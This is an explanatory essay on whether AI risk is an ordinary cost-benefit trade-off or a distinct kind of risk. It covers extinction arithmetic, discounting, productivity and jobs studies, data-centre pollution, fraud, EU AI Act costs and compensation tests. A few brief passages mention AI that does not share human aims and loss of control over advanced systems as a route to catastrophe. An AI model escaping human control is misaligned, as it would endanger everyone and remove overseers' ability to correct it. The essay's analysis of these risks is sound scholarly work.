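# Is AI risk an ordinary cost-benefit trade-off or a distinct kind of risk?

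## Two questions in dispute and the terms they use

People disagree about how to weigh the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) against its harms. Many people treat AI like cars, medicines or power stations, estimating its benefits and harms and looking for rules that leave people better off overall. Others think the most capable systems pose a different kind of danger, up to human extinction. Still others do not fear this but deny that benefits to some people can excuse grave harm to others. The disagreement affects which models companies release, what governments forbid and how much anyone spends on safety.

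Developers already face such choices. In April, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had declared its newest model, Claude Mythos, too powerful and dangerous to release to the broader public. The model was unusually good at hacking. A hypothetical case with round numbers shows more easily where people disagree. Suppose releasing a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but also carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

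An analyst who weighs costs against benefits multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. American agencies value an avoided death at about $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of them is an expected loss of $1 billion. The benefits are 200 times as large, so the analyst would release the model, probably after looking for safeguards that reduce the expected loss by more than they cost.

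Someone who rejects the trade-off would do so before calculating expected costs and benefits, because the people who would die are mostly not those who would profit, and none of the potential victims agreed to the risk. On this view, the developer has to prevent the harm or withhold the model.

If the disaster would instead kill everyone, with the odds unchanged, the loss would be $80 quadrillion (eight billion deaths at $10 million each). The expected loss would be $8 trillion, which is forty times the benefit. The analyst, using the same arithmetic as before, now withholds the model too.

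### Kind and method

The first question, the question of kind, is whether AI risk differs in structure from familiar risks or is a familiar risk that may be very large. The second, the question of method, is whether *cost-benefit analysis* is the right way to judge that risk. Cost-benefit analysis means adding up expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money, and comparing the totals.

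People often treat these two questions as one. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are at bottom disagreements about whether AI is "normal". He considers bubbles, lost jobs and an early period of safety chaos normal for a new technology, but would not consider a system that improves itself normal. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They read Thompson as arguing that because AI is abnormal, governments need extraordinary powers over what companies may sell. They answer that such powers have drawbacks of their own and need a strong justification for any technology.

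*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the opposite combination of answers. It denies that AI is normal but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, since an abnormal technology makes it more urgent not to slow down one's own defences. Thompson may well be right that people are arguing about whether AI is normal, but answering that question would not settle what to do about AI.

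The question of method is just as independent, and writers on AI have taken up, or come near, all four combinations of answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to treating AI risk as an ordinary cost-benefit trade-off. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they place AI in line with electricity and the internet, but they reject numerical cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophes because it lacks well-grounded probabilities. In a 2023 talk for the Markus Academy, the Stanford economist Charles Jones called AI "fundamentally different" from nuclear technology because it combines a risk of extinction with enormous potential benefits. Yet his *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) prices the danger with tools that economists had applied to Covid-19 deaths. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, argued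 in his May 2026 Giblin Lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*, that extinction belongs in a category of its own but that economists should still use cost-benefit analysis.

On the side of refusal, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason points in *AI and Asbestos* to familiar harms such as lost jobs and damaged communities, and denies that benefits elsewhere make them acceptable. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) say that judging AI is not like weighing a drug against its side effects, because the risk is global and extinction is permanent.

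| | Weigh costs and benefits | Refuse the trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kind of risk** | Narayanan and Kapoor (nearly) | Bjarnason |
| **Distinct kind of risk** | Jones; Leigh | Hendrycks and colleagues (until the risk is negligible) |

Some of these placements are loose. Jones set AI apart from nuclear technology mainly because of its benefits, and he likened AI risk to climate risk in the same talk, so he belongs less firmly in the lower row than Leigh does. Hendrycks and colleagues refuse the trade only until developers have reduced existential risk to a negligible level, for example under 0.001% per century. A firmer refusal could start from law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) approaches the threat through the right to life, which it treats as the core right from which the others derive.

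You also can't tell who will be more cautious from the method they use. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who weighs everything. Leigh reports that under some of their assumptions, the planner would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The threshold of Hendrycks and colleagues can be less strict than cost-benefit analysis. A 0.001% chance of killing everyone, priced as in the invented case, is an expected loss of $800 billion, four times the benefit of release. A cost-benefit analyst would therefore block a single release that used up the century's whole allowance, while their rule would permit it.

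### The terms

The *expected value* of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $100. Anyone who decides by expected value considers a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths and 100 certain deaths equally bad. Many people are reluctant to accept this, and much of the argument over method is about whether they should.

The $10 million in the example is the *value of a statistical life*. Economists derive it from *willingness to pay*, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This is a rate for small reductions in risk, not a price at which people would sell their lives. Gilson (2026), in a plain-language account of Jones's work, notes that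 the US government generally uses the figure for health, safety and environmental rules.

The rate becomes less reliable as the risk grows. It values a 1% chance of death at $100,000 per person, which is already more than US output per head (about $86,000 a year), and hardly anyone could pay the $10 million that certain death would imply. The rate may also fail for very small risks. The legal scholar Richard Posner conjectured that people might demand no compensation at all for minuscule ones. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, rejects the adjustment he based on this conjecture, arguing that the value of a life does not change with the probability of losing it. The article multiplies $5 million by six billion people to get $30 quadrillion, and notes that this sum leaves out future lives.

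Weighing future lives against present ones raises the question of *discounting*, which means giving a gain or loss less weight the further off it is. At 5% a year, $1 million due in a century is worth about $7,600 today. Leigh says that much of economics uses rates of 3% to 5%. He finds these sensible for income but much less so for survival, because at 5% one person alive now outweighs eight billion people living 500 years from now. (Over 500 years, a 5% rate reduces the weight by a factor of about 39 billion, and a 1% rate by a factor of only about 145.) Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a distant danger and still reach opposite conclusions because they chose different discount rates.

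An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who take no part in the decision. The developer in the invented case collects revenue from the release but could pay for only a small fraction of the harm from a million deaths, so release may benefit the company even when it is a net loss for society. Leigh extends the point to people not yet born, who cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. The same problem arises between countries, since each government has reason to hope that another will pay for safety.

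This arithmetic needs probabilities. Economists speak of *risk*, in the narrow sense, when they can base a probability on data or a good model, and of *deep uncertainty* (or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight) when they cannot. Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, and long records support that number. Narayanan and Kapoor cite car accidents as a case where estimates can be based on past events, and poker as one where they can be based on a precise model. They find neither kind of support for estimates of AI catastrophe, where forecasters offer personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

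How much this matters depends on the probability at which the verdict changes. In the invented case, if the disaster kills everyone, the analyst should release the model when the probability of disaster is below 1 in 400,000 and hold it back when it is above. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 1 in 4 million from 1 in 40,000 for an event that has never happened. Leigh accepts that the probabilities are uncertain but draws the opposite lesson, that not knowing the odds is a reason to spend more on prevention when the downside is terminal.

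*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which survivors could never recover. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of that risk to AI that does not share human aims. These estimates are personal judgements of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

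### When a risk differs in kind

A very large risk can still be an ordinary one. If eight billion deaths differ from a million only in number, AI is at most a large ordinary risk, and calling it distinct adds nothing. AI risk is distinct only if it has a feature that an ordinary risk would lack however large it became.

Leigh's candidate is the absence of recovery. Recessions, wars and pandemics can be terrible, but they follow a pattern in which output falls, people die, and the survivors rebuild. Extinction leaves nobody to rebuild. He puts the contrast into a standard formula for social welfare:

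W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, and e^(−ρt) discounts that wellbeing at the rate ρ. The integral adds up the discounted wellbeing over all future time, and E takes the average over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In an ordinary disaster, consumption falls for some years and then recovers. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so every later term in the sum is zero.

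Death tolls don't show whether humanity can recover from a disaster. The tolls of a plague that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone differ by only one percentage point, but the first plague leaves 80 million people who can have children and start again.

How much the difference matters depends on how much moral weight one gives to people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished the total view, on which the total amount of wellbeing is what counts, from person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the eight billion people alive but harms nobody else. The loss is then a very large number of ordinary deaths, and most of the structural difference disappears. A high discount rate has nearly the same effect. Leigh finds it hard to believe that further lives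 worth living have no moral value. Jones gives future generations no weight in his baseline and still finds that spending large sums on safety is justified. This strengthens his case for spending but weakens any reason to call the risk distinct.

Societies have usually learned to manage a technology by suffering its failures and then changing the rules, as Thompson's examples of meatpacking and coal mining suggest. On either view, extinction differs from ordinary risks in this respect, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A difference of this sort may change what kind of policy is best, as well as how strict it should be. *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (2024) presents an economic model in which "normal" AI risks call for a trade-off that varies by degree, whereas for existential risks the best policy is either to prohibit the technology or to leave it alone.

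Leigh's distinction, though, is about extinction from any cause, including an asteroid. It applies to AI only if AI could cause extinction, which is a separate and much-disputed claim. Even then, it would cover only some of AI's effects. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, describes AI as predictable in its median effects but with extreme risks in the tail. A biased hiring tool and a loss of control over advanced systems need not be risks of the same kind, so it seems better to ask whether each harm is a distinct kind of risk than to ask this about AI as a whole.

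## Counting AI's present costs and benefits

The analyst in the invented case started from a benefit of $200 billion. In practice, somebody has to estimate both the benefit and the costs. Every such estimate compares the world with AI to the world as it would have been without it. Nobody can observe that second world, so economists look for people or firms that can stand in for it.

### Productivity and output

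Software offers some of the best data, because developers adopted AI early and record each step of their work on the platform GitHub. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers there, using Microsoft's internal records to help date each person's first use of an AI tool. They matched every adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, since many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Using all three increased commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

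The gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what follows:

Y = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

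Y is finished software, A is the code that AI produces and H is human effort. The exponent −3 is calculated from the elasticity of 0.25 as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. If human effort then stays the same, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Releasing an app benefits people only if they use it. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. We cannot tell from the data whether the extra apps are poor or people have yet to find them. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use. The findings may not apply to other work, because software is AI's most advanced application.

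Other studies of programming give quite different numbers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers. It attributes 29% of Python functions from the United States to AI, but estimates that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Part of the gap is probably because Demirer and colleagues measured adopters and included the newest agents. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive.

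Forecasts for whole economies vary even more. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of economic activity that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that activity. He estimates a share of roughly 5% and a saving of 15%, which raises productivity by about 0.7% over the decade. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel apply the same formula to other evidence and get a median estimate of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, ten times as much. Goldman Sachs economists forecast in 2023 that AI could add 7% to global output over ten years.

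These forecasters disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will do profitably within the decade and how much it will save on each. The bottlenecks in software support the lower figures. New products and faster research, which Acemoglu's formula mostly leaves out, would support the higher ones. All these figures are forecasts, so none of them measures what AI has already added.

Gross domestic product (GDP) also leaves out much of what people do with AI at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied internet browsing records and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, think home use will probably make up a substantial share of AI's economic impact. If a chatbot halves the time a family spends planning a holiday, the family benefits, but GDP does not include the time saved.

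### What users gain and what companies earn

*Consumer surplus* is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. The working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimated it by asking American adults whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month in return for money. It surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and each person made one such choice. In the March 2026 survey, users required an average of $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in the earlier survey.

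The median valuation was only $11.40. If every user had that valuation, the total would be about $16 billion, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the surplus. Their benefit counts like anyone else's, but it is the hardest part to measure. According to slides on the 2024 estimate hosted by Ivey Business School, about 56% of adopters would rather keep the tools than take $1, and 12% would rather keep them than take $400. The average therefore depends heavily on how much more than $400 that 12% would want, which can't be determined from the choices they were offered.

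People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so this method gives higher totals than asking what they would pay. The survey values each person's access separately, but a student may want a chatbot mainly because the rest of the class has one. In that case, the whole class could lose access with less harm than the separate answers imply. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026.

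Company revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits to users because it leaves out whatever they would have paid on top of the price, including the whole value of free use. For 2024, the Ivey Business School slides put consumer surplus at $97 billion and American revenue from AI tools at about $7 billion.

Revenue can also exceed the social benefit. Much of it pays for chips, electricity and engineers that could have produced something else. If a law firm moves a $1 million contract from one AI company to another, the second company gains $1 million in revenue, but society gains only any improvement in the service the law firm receives. A fraudster's subscription adds as much to revenue as a nurse's. Company accounts leave out externalities unless a tax or court ruling makes the company pay for them.

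### Jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment across age groups and occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

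The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals.

The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. The evidence in favour of AI as a cause is that the declines are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to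 complement their own work.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Exposure to either AI or remote work, taken alone, predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When both are considered together, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI mostly disappears. Lambert and Schindler argue that this is because juniors are harder to supervise and train at a distance.

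The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites two studies, by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, that found either no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived or no rise in unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work and kept widening into 2026.

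A natural experiment avoids much of this problem. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub when its coding assistant Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Large firms find it easier to buy new software when a contract is up for review, and the review dates were fixed before Copilot existed. An early review therefore raised a firm's chance of adopting Copilot early, roughly as random assignment would.

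A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and they hired about 51 technical workers a quarter instead of 55. If the whole difference comes from firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, hiring at those firms fell by 29%, to about 39 a quarter. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, but hiring of experienced ones did not fall, and departures did not rise.

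This is better evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring than any comparison of occupations can give. It covers one tool at large firms, though, and Raymond and Dillon warn that the rejected applicants may find work elsewhere. The lost hires came to under 0.2% of each firm's headcount per quarter. By their estimate, at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 had causes other than AI. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

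Such results still have to be converted into a cost. Suppose a graduate misses an $80,000 job, searches for three months and then takes one at $60,000. The graduate earns $45,000 that year, $35,000 less than the first job would have paid. The firm saves a salary, so a cost-benefit analyst treats much of the loss as a transfer and counts the idle months and any lasting damage to the graduate's skills as the net cost. Lambert and Schindler add that people become experienced workers through early jobs. A firm that stops training juniors saves money now but leaves other firms with fewer seniors to hire later. None of these studies puts a money value on this effect.

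### Electricity, carbon and air pollution

Pollution is easier to price, because economists have studied power stations for decades. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applies their methods to about 2,800 American data centres. He estimates each site's annual electricity use by multiplying its power capacity by the hours in a year and the share of capacity it probably uses (55%), with an allowance for cooling and other overheads. The total for 2025 is about 250 terawatt-hours, or 5–6% of American electricity. He then assigns each site the average emissions of its regional grid.

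Muller then calculates the damage from local pollution and greenhouse gases separately. For local pollution, a model estimates how the emissions change the level of fine particles in every county, and how many people of each age die early as a result. Each death counts as $10 million, the value of a statistical life from the invented case. For greenhouse gases, Muller multiplies each ton of carbon dioxide by a *social cost of carbon* of $190, an estimate of all the future damage from that ton. The total for 2025 is $24.6 billion, 80% of it from greenhouse gases.

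The total depends considerably on the assumptions. Using an older official carbon price of $50 a ton lowers it to $9.9 billion, while assuming a higher rate of use at the sites raises it to $33.6 billion. Average grid emissions may also be the wrong measure, because a new data centre may keep an old coal plant running that would otherwise have closed. Muller's total includes the cost of deaths but omits illness, water and noise.

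Most of this computing is not AI. Bove (2026), in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, reports that Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the damage to AI. Bove describes the whole $25 billion as a health cost, but most of it is future climate damage. If AI raises American GDP by 0.5%, the $3.7 billion equals 2.4% of the gain. AI would have to add only about 0.012% to GDP to match that damage, though GDP overstates the benefit, since it does not deduct wear on the chips.

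Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*, estimate only the illness and death caused by pollution from data centres. Caltech reported their projection that pollution from power plants and backup diesel generators would cause about 1,300 deaths a year by 2030, within a range of 940 to 1,590. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths amount to $13 billion a year, compared with about $5 billion for the local pollution in Muller's total. The two estimates do not conflict, since the first is for 2030 and Muller's is for 2025. Muller also objects that the earlier work relied on state-level electricity data from 2023.

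National totals also don't show how the damage varies by location. Data centres in Texas and Virginia cause 30% of it. In North Dakota, the pollution costs over five times what the state's data-processing industry contributes to GDP. Bove cites a study, commissioned by a Virginia conservation group, that estimated the health damage from one site with its own generators at $53 million to $99 million a year.

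If demand from data centres raises electricity bills by pushing up the price of power from existing plants, the plants' owners gain roughly what households lose, so the net cost to society is small. New plants and power lines, by contrast, use up real resources. American politicians have concentrated on who pays for these. HEC Paris reports that in July 2026 the White House widened a voluntary pledge for large operators to fund the generation and grid equipment that their projects need.

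### An example with one harm left out

Muller's figures can be applied to a hypothetical data centre that draws 100 megawatts on average, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Suppose its owner and customers together gain $60 million a year after paying for electricity, chips, staff and all their other expenses. An assessor who counted only that net gain would approve the project.

Dividing $24.6 billion by 250 million megawatt-hours gives about $98 of pollution damage per megawatt-hour. For this data centre, that comes to $86 million a year, which neither the owner nor the customers pay.

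| | Pollution left out | Carbon at $190 a ton | Carbon at $50 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to owner and customers | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Pollution damage | not counted | −$86m | −$35m |
| **Net result** | **+$60m** | **−$26m** | **+$25m** |

Counting the harm at $190 a ton turns the project's net gain into a net loss, and using the lower carbon price turns it back into a gain. The project breaks even when carbon costs a little under $120 a ton. Even at $190, an analyst might not reject the project. If clean electricity cost an extra $30 per megawatt-hour and removed the pollution, it would add $26 million to the bill and leave a net gain of $34 million. Requiring clean power would then be better than either approving the original plan or forbidding it.

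### Fraud and other misuse

There is no comparable estimate for AI-enabled fraud, though some individual losses have been large. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which they used AI-generated likenesses of his colleagues. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, but this total covers every method of online fraud, and many victims never file a report or learn how the criminals deceived them.

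An assessment needs to isolate the extra fraud that AI causes, and sorting cases by method would not do this, because some of the criminals who now clone voices would otherwise have sent ordinary emails. Banks also use AI to catch fraud, which counts as a benefit. Most analysts count the victim's full loss as a cost and ignore the thief's gain, although strict bookkeeping would treat the theft as a transfer because the money still exists. The time that everyone else spends on checks and return calls is a cost either way, but hardly anyone measures it.

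### An official assessment of an AI rule

Governments face the same gaps when they assess AI rules. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act estimated that a typical high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and compliance checks another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

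The Commission listed the benefits as greater trust in AI and fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, but it gave none of them a money value. It could therefore say what the rule would cost, but could not calculate whether the benefits exceeded the costs. The assessment also came before ChatGPT and could not cover the duties for general-purpose models that legislators added later.

Critics disputed even the costs. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and a small firm with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Most of the small firm's cost came from setting up a quality management system from scratch, which the study behind the Commission's assessment had put at €193,000 to €330,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked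 on that study, replied that Mueller had treated a maximum as typical. They said that many firms already have such systems and that most AI falls outside the high-risk rules.

Even without a monetary value for the benefits, an analyst can calculate how large they would have to be to match the costs. At the upper end of the Commission's figures, a supplier's costs are €14,500 per system, or €1.45 million for a hundred systems. The benefits would match suppliers' costs if the rule prevented one harm of that size per hundred systems. A reader can judge whether that is plausible for software that screens job applicants. If Mueller's figure of €400,000 per system is right, the rule would have to prevent €40 million in harm per hundred systems.

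### Costs that resist pricing

The $172 billion of consumer surplus from AI exceeds the $3.7 billion in pollution costs by about $168 billion a year. That difference omits AI's productivity gains at work, but it also omits lost junior jobs, fraud, and several harms that are even harder to price.

The main problem with some of these effects is that they haven't been measured. The Federation of American Scientists lists noise, light, and heavy use of water and land among the burdens of data centres, and finds no scientific consensus on how to measure AI's environmental effects. Economists could estimate the cost of noise by comparing house prices near data centres and further away, once enough houses had sold. But willingness to pay rises with income. A rich neighbourhood might pay $500 per household for quiet and a poor one $100, although both lose the same sleep. Muller avoids this problem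 for deaths by valuing every life equally, but economists can't make the same correction with house prices.

Other harms have no single victim who could report a loss. Each convincing fake makes people slightly less willing to believe genuine recordings. A court may then doubt reliable evidence, or a politician may dismiss a real tape as a forgery. No single fake causes much of this harm, and trust in recordings has no price because nobody can buy it separately. To value the loss, economists would first have to guess how much people would have trusted recordings without AI.

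Injuries to people's rights and dignity are even harder to measure. If a biased program rejects a qualified applicant, an economist can estimate the lost wages, but the unfair treatment is a further wrong, which most legal systems forbid no matter how much the employer would pay to continue. Researchers can ask people how much money would make up for such harms, but some refuse to name any sum. A parent whose daughter's classmates have passed around an AI-made nude picture of her might well refuse. Researchers often discard these refusals as protest answers, so the average leaves out people who may mind the harm most.

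## Objections to trading one person's harm for another's benefit

The people who gain from AI are often not the people it hurts. Chatbot users enjoy the consumer surplus, while the soot from a power station falls on whoever lives downwind. A cost-benefit analyst subtracts one group's losses from the other group's gains, as though a single person had both. Some critics object to the subtraction itself, and would still object if economists could price all these harms accurately.

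### Bjarnason's argument

Bjarnason gives a blunt version of the objection in *AI and Asbestos*, written in 2024. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI does serious harm to jobs, politics, the arts and local communities.
2. People who carry on regardless excuse the harm in one of two ways. On the "offset" model, good done elsewhere makes up for it. On the "trade-off" model, the harm is "worth it" because of some other benefit.
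3. An offset leaves the harm in place, and usually nobody has concrete evidence that the promised good happens.
4. A trade-off also leaves the harm in place, and the person who calls it worthwhile is often the one who benefits.
5. Neither excuse therefore justifies carrying on, and people who admit the harms but carry on do as much damage as people who deny them.

None of these steps requires AI to be a new kind of risk, so someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction can accept the whole argument.

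The claim about offsets is too strong for some harms. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so removing a ton in Kenya cancels a ton emitted in Virginia, provided the removal really happens. Fine particles do most of their damage nearer the source, so cleaner air in Kenya doesn't help a Virginian with asthma. Most of the damage in Muller's total for American data centres comes from greenhouse gases, which offsets could in principle cancel. For those gases, Bjarnason's doubt about the evidence is the better objection.

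The last step depends on how much one use of AI supports the others. Bjarnason says that people who try to pick out "just the good stuff" contribute to the harms anyway. That is plausible for subscribers to a general-purpose chatbot, who help pay for the model's other uses, but much less so for a hospital that runs a scan-reading program on its own machines.

### Replacing "AI" with "asbestos"

Bjarnason quotes a typical blog post whose author has tried various AI tools, found most of them unremarkable, and sees real potential in three uses. He then replaces "AI" with "asbestos" and remarks, "Nothing in the text prevents the harms." Bjarnason (2024) makes the same comparison in a short dialogue from April, in which someone defends a cheap, flawed but very effective product that turns out to be asbestos.

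Asbestos was useful too, so listing a product's good uses isn't enough to show that it is acceptable. The blogger also needs to show that the harms are small or preventable.

But the same sentence could be about penicillin, which occasionally kills people who are allergic to it. Nothing in that text would prevent the allergic deaths either, yet few people would want to ban penicillin. The asbestos version sounds absurd because readers already know how asbestos turned out. To apply the same verdict to AI, Bjarnason would have to show that AI's harms are as hard to contain as those of asbestos and its benefits as easy to get elsewhere, but the substitution only assumes this.

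People can also reject asbestos by weighing costs and benefits. A witness in the Canadian Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, agreed that it is important to help workers reduce the risk when risk and benefit conflict, but said of asbestos that "the benefit is just not worth it". On this view, the mistake was a bad estimate. Bjarnason could answer that industry campaigners against bans kept producing such estimates by stressing cheap car parts and water purification. That is a good reason to distrust estimates from interested parties, but not to stop weighing costs and benefits.

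His complaint is narrower than it first appears, since he accuses AI's moderate defenders of not "even so much as gesturing towards" prevention. Some economists do more. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Joshua Gans recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. But those experiments could still harm the people involved in them.

### Winners who could pay but need not

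Economists have a more careful version of the trade-off model. Many earlier economists added up different people's satisfactions, which Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The cautious alternative is the Pareto test, which a change passes only if somebody gains and nobody loses, but hardly any real policy passes.

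Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks therefore proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners *could* compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Kaldor's example, Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. Kaldor held that whether the landowners should actually be compensated was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

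Suppose an AI translation service saves a million customers $100 a year each and costs 5,000 translators $12,000 a year each.

| | Customers | Translators | Kaldor-Hicks | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No compensation** | +$100m | −$60m | passes | fails |
| **Each customer pays $60 to the translators** | +$40m | $0 | passes | passes |

Cost-benefit analysis is in effect the Kaldor-Hicks test, so an analyst would approve the service whether or not anybody compensates the translators. Hicks knew that reformers seldom compensated the losers. He wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policy a bad name. He did not think losers should always be compensated, but he advised economists to judge each reform together with a compensation scheme, including the cost of running it. If every dollar that reaches a translator costs the customers $1.20, they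 pay $72 million and still gain $28 million. Above about $1.67 per dollar, compensation would cost the customers more than they gain from the service.

Hicks also discussed the unsympathetic reply that the losers should have allowed for the risk, and he thought it probably decisive for inventions. The reply seems harsh on someone who trained as a translator in 2010 and could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT.

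The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass it and then so can the reversal of that change. Feldman explains that this cannot happen if relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit studies normally assume. That assumption is reasonable for one data centre, but much less so for a technology that could make many kinds of professional work cheap at once.

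### Weighting gains and losses by income

An analyst can meet part of the objection by giving more weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people:

Weighted net benefit = Σ wᵢ·bᵢ, where wᵢ = (Y/yᵢ)^η

Here bᵢ is person i's gain or loss in dollars, yᵢ is that person's income, Y is a reference income, and η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If customers earn the reference income of $80,000 and translators earn $40,000, then η = 1 gives the translators a weight of 2. Their loss counts as $120 million, and the service fails by $20 million. With η = 0.5, the weight is about 1.4 and the service passes by $15 million.

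The choice of η is an ethical judgement that no market price can settle. *Distribution and Disputation* warns that analysts will seem irrelevant if they ignore distribution and biased if they build in rash ethical judgements. It notes that Germany has included distributional effects in its social cost of carbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes the American government's 2023 revision of its cost-benefit guidelines as a notable step towards normative economics. The revised guidelines allowed agencies to use distributional weights, but the Trump administration revoked the guidelines in 2025.

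Concern about who gains and who loses can also change the advice given to AI companies. *Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper, models firms that care about more than profit. In its model, a firm that values overall welfare should charge close to what its AI costs to run, because efficiency gains outweigh distributional concerns, but a firm that mainly wants to protect jobs should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers.

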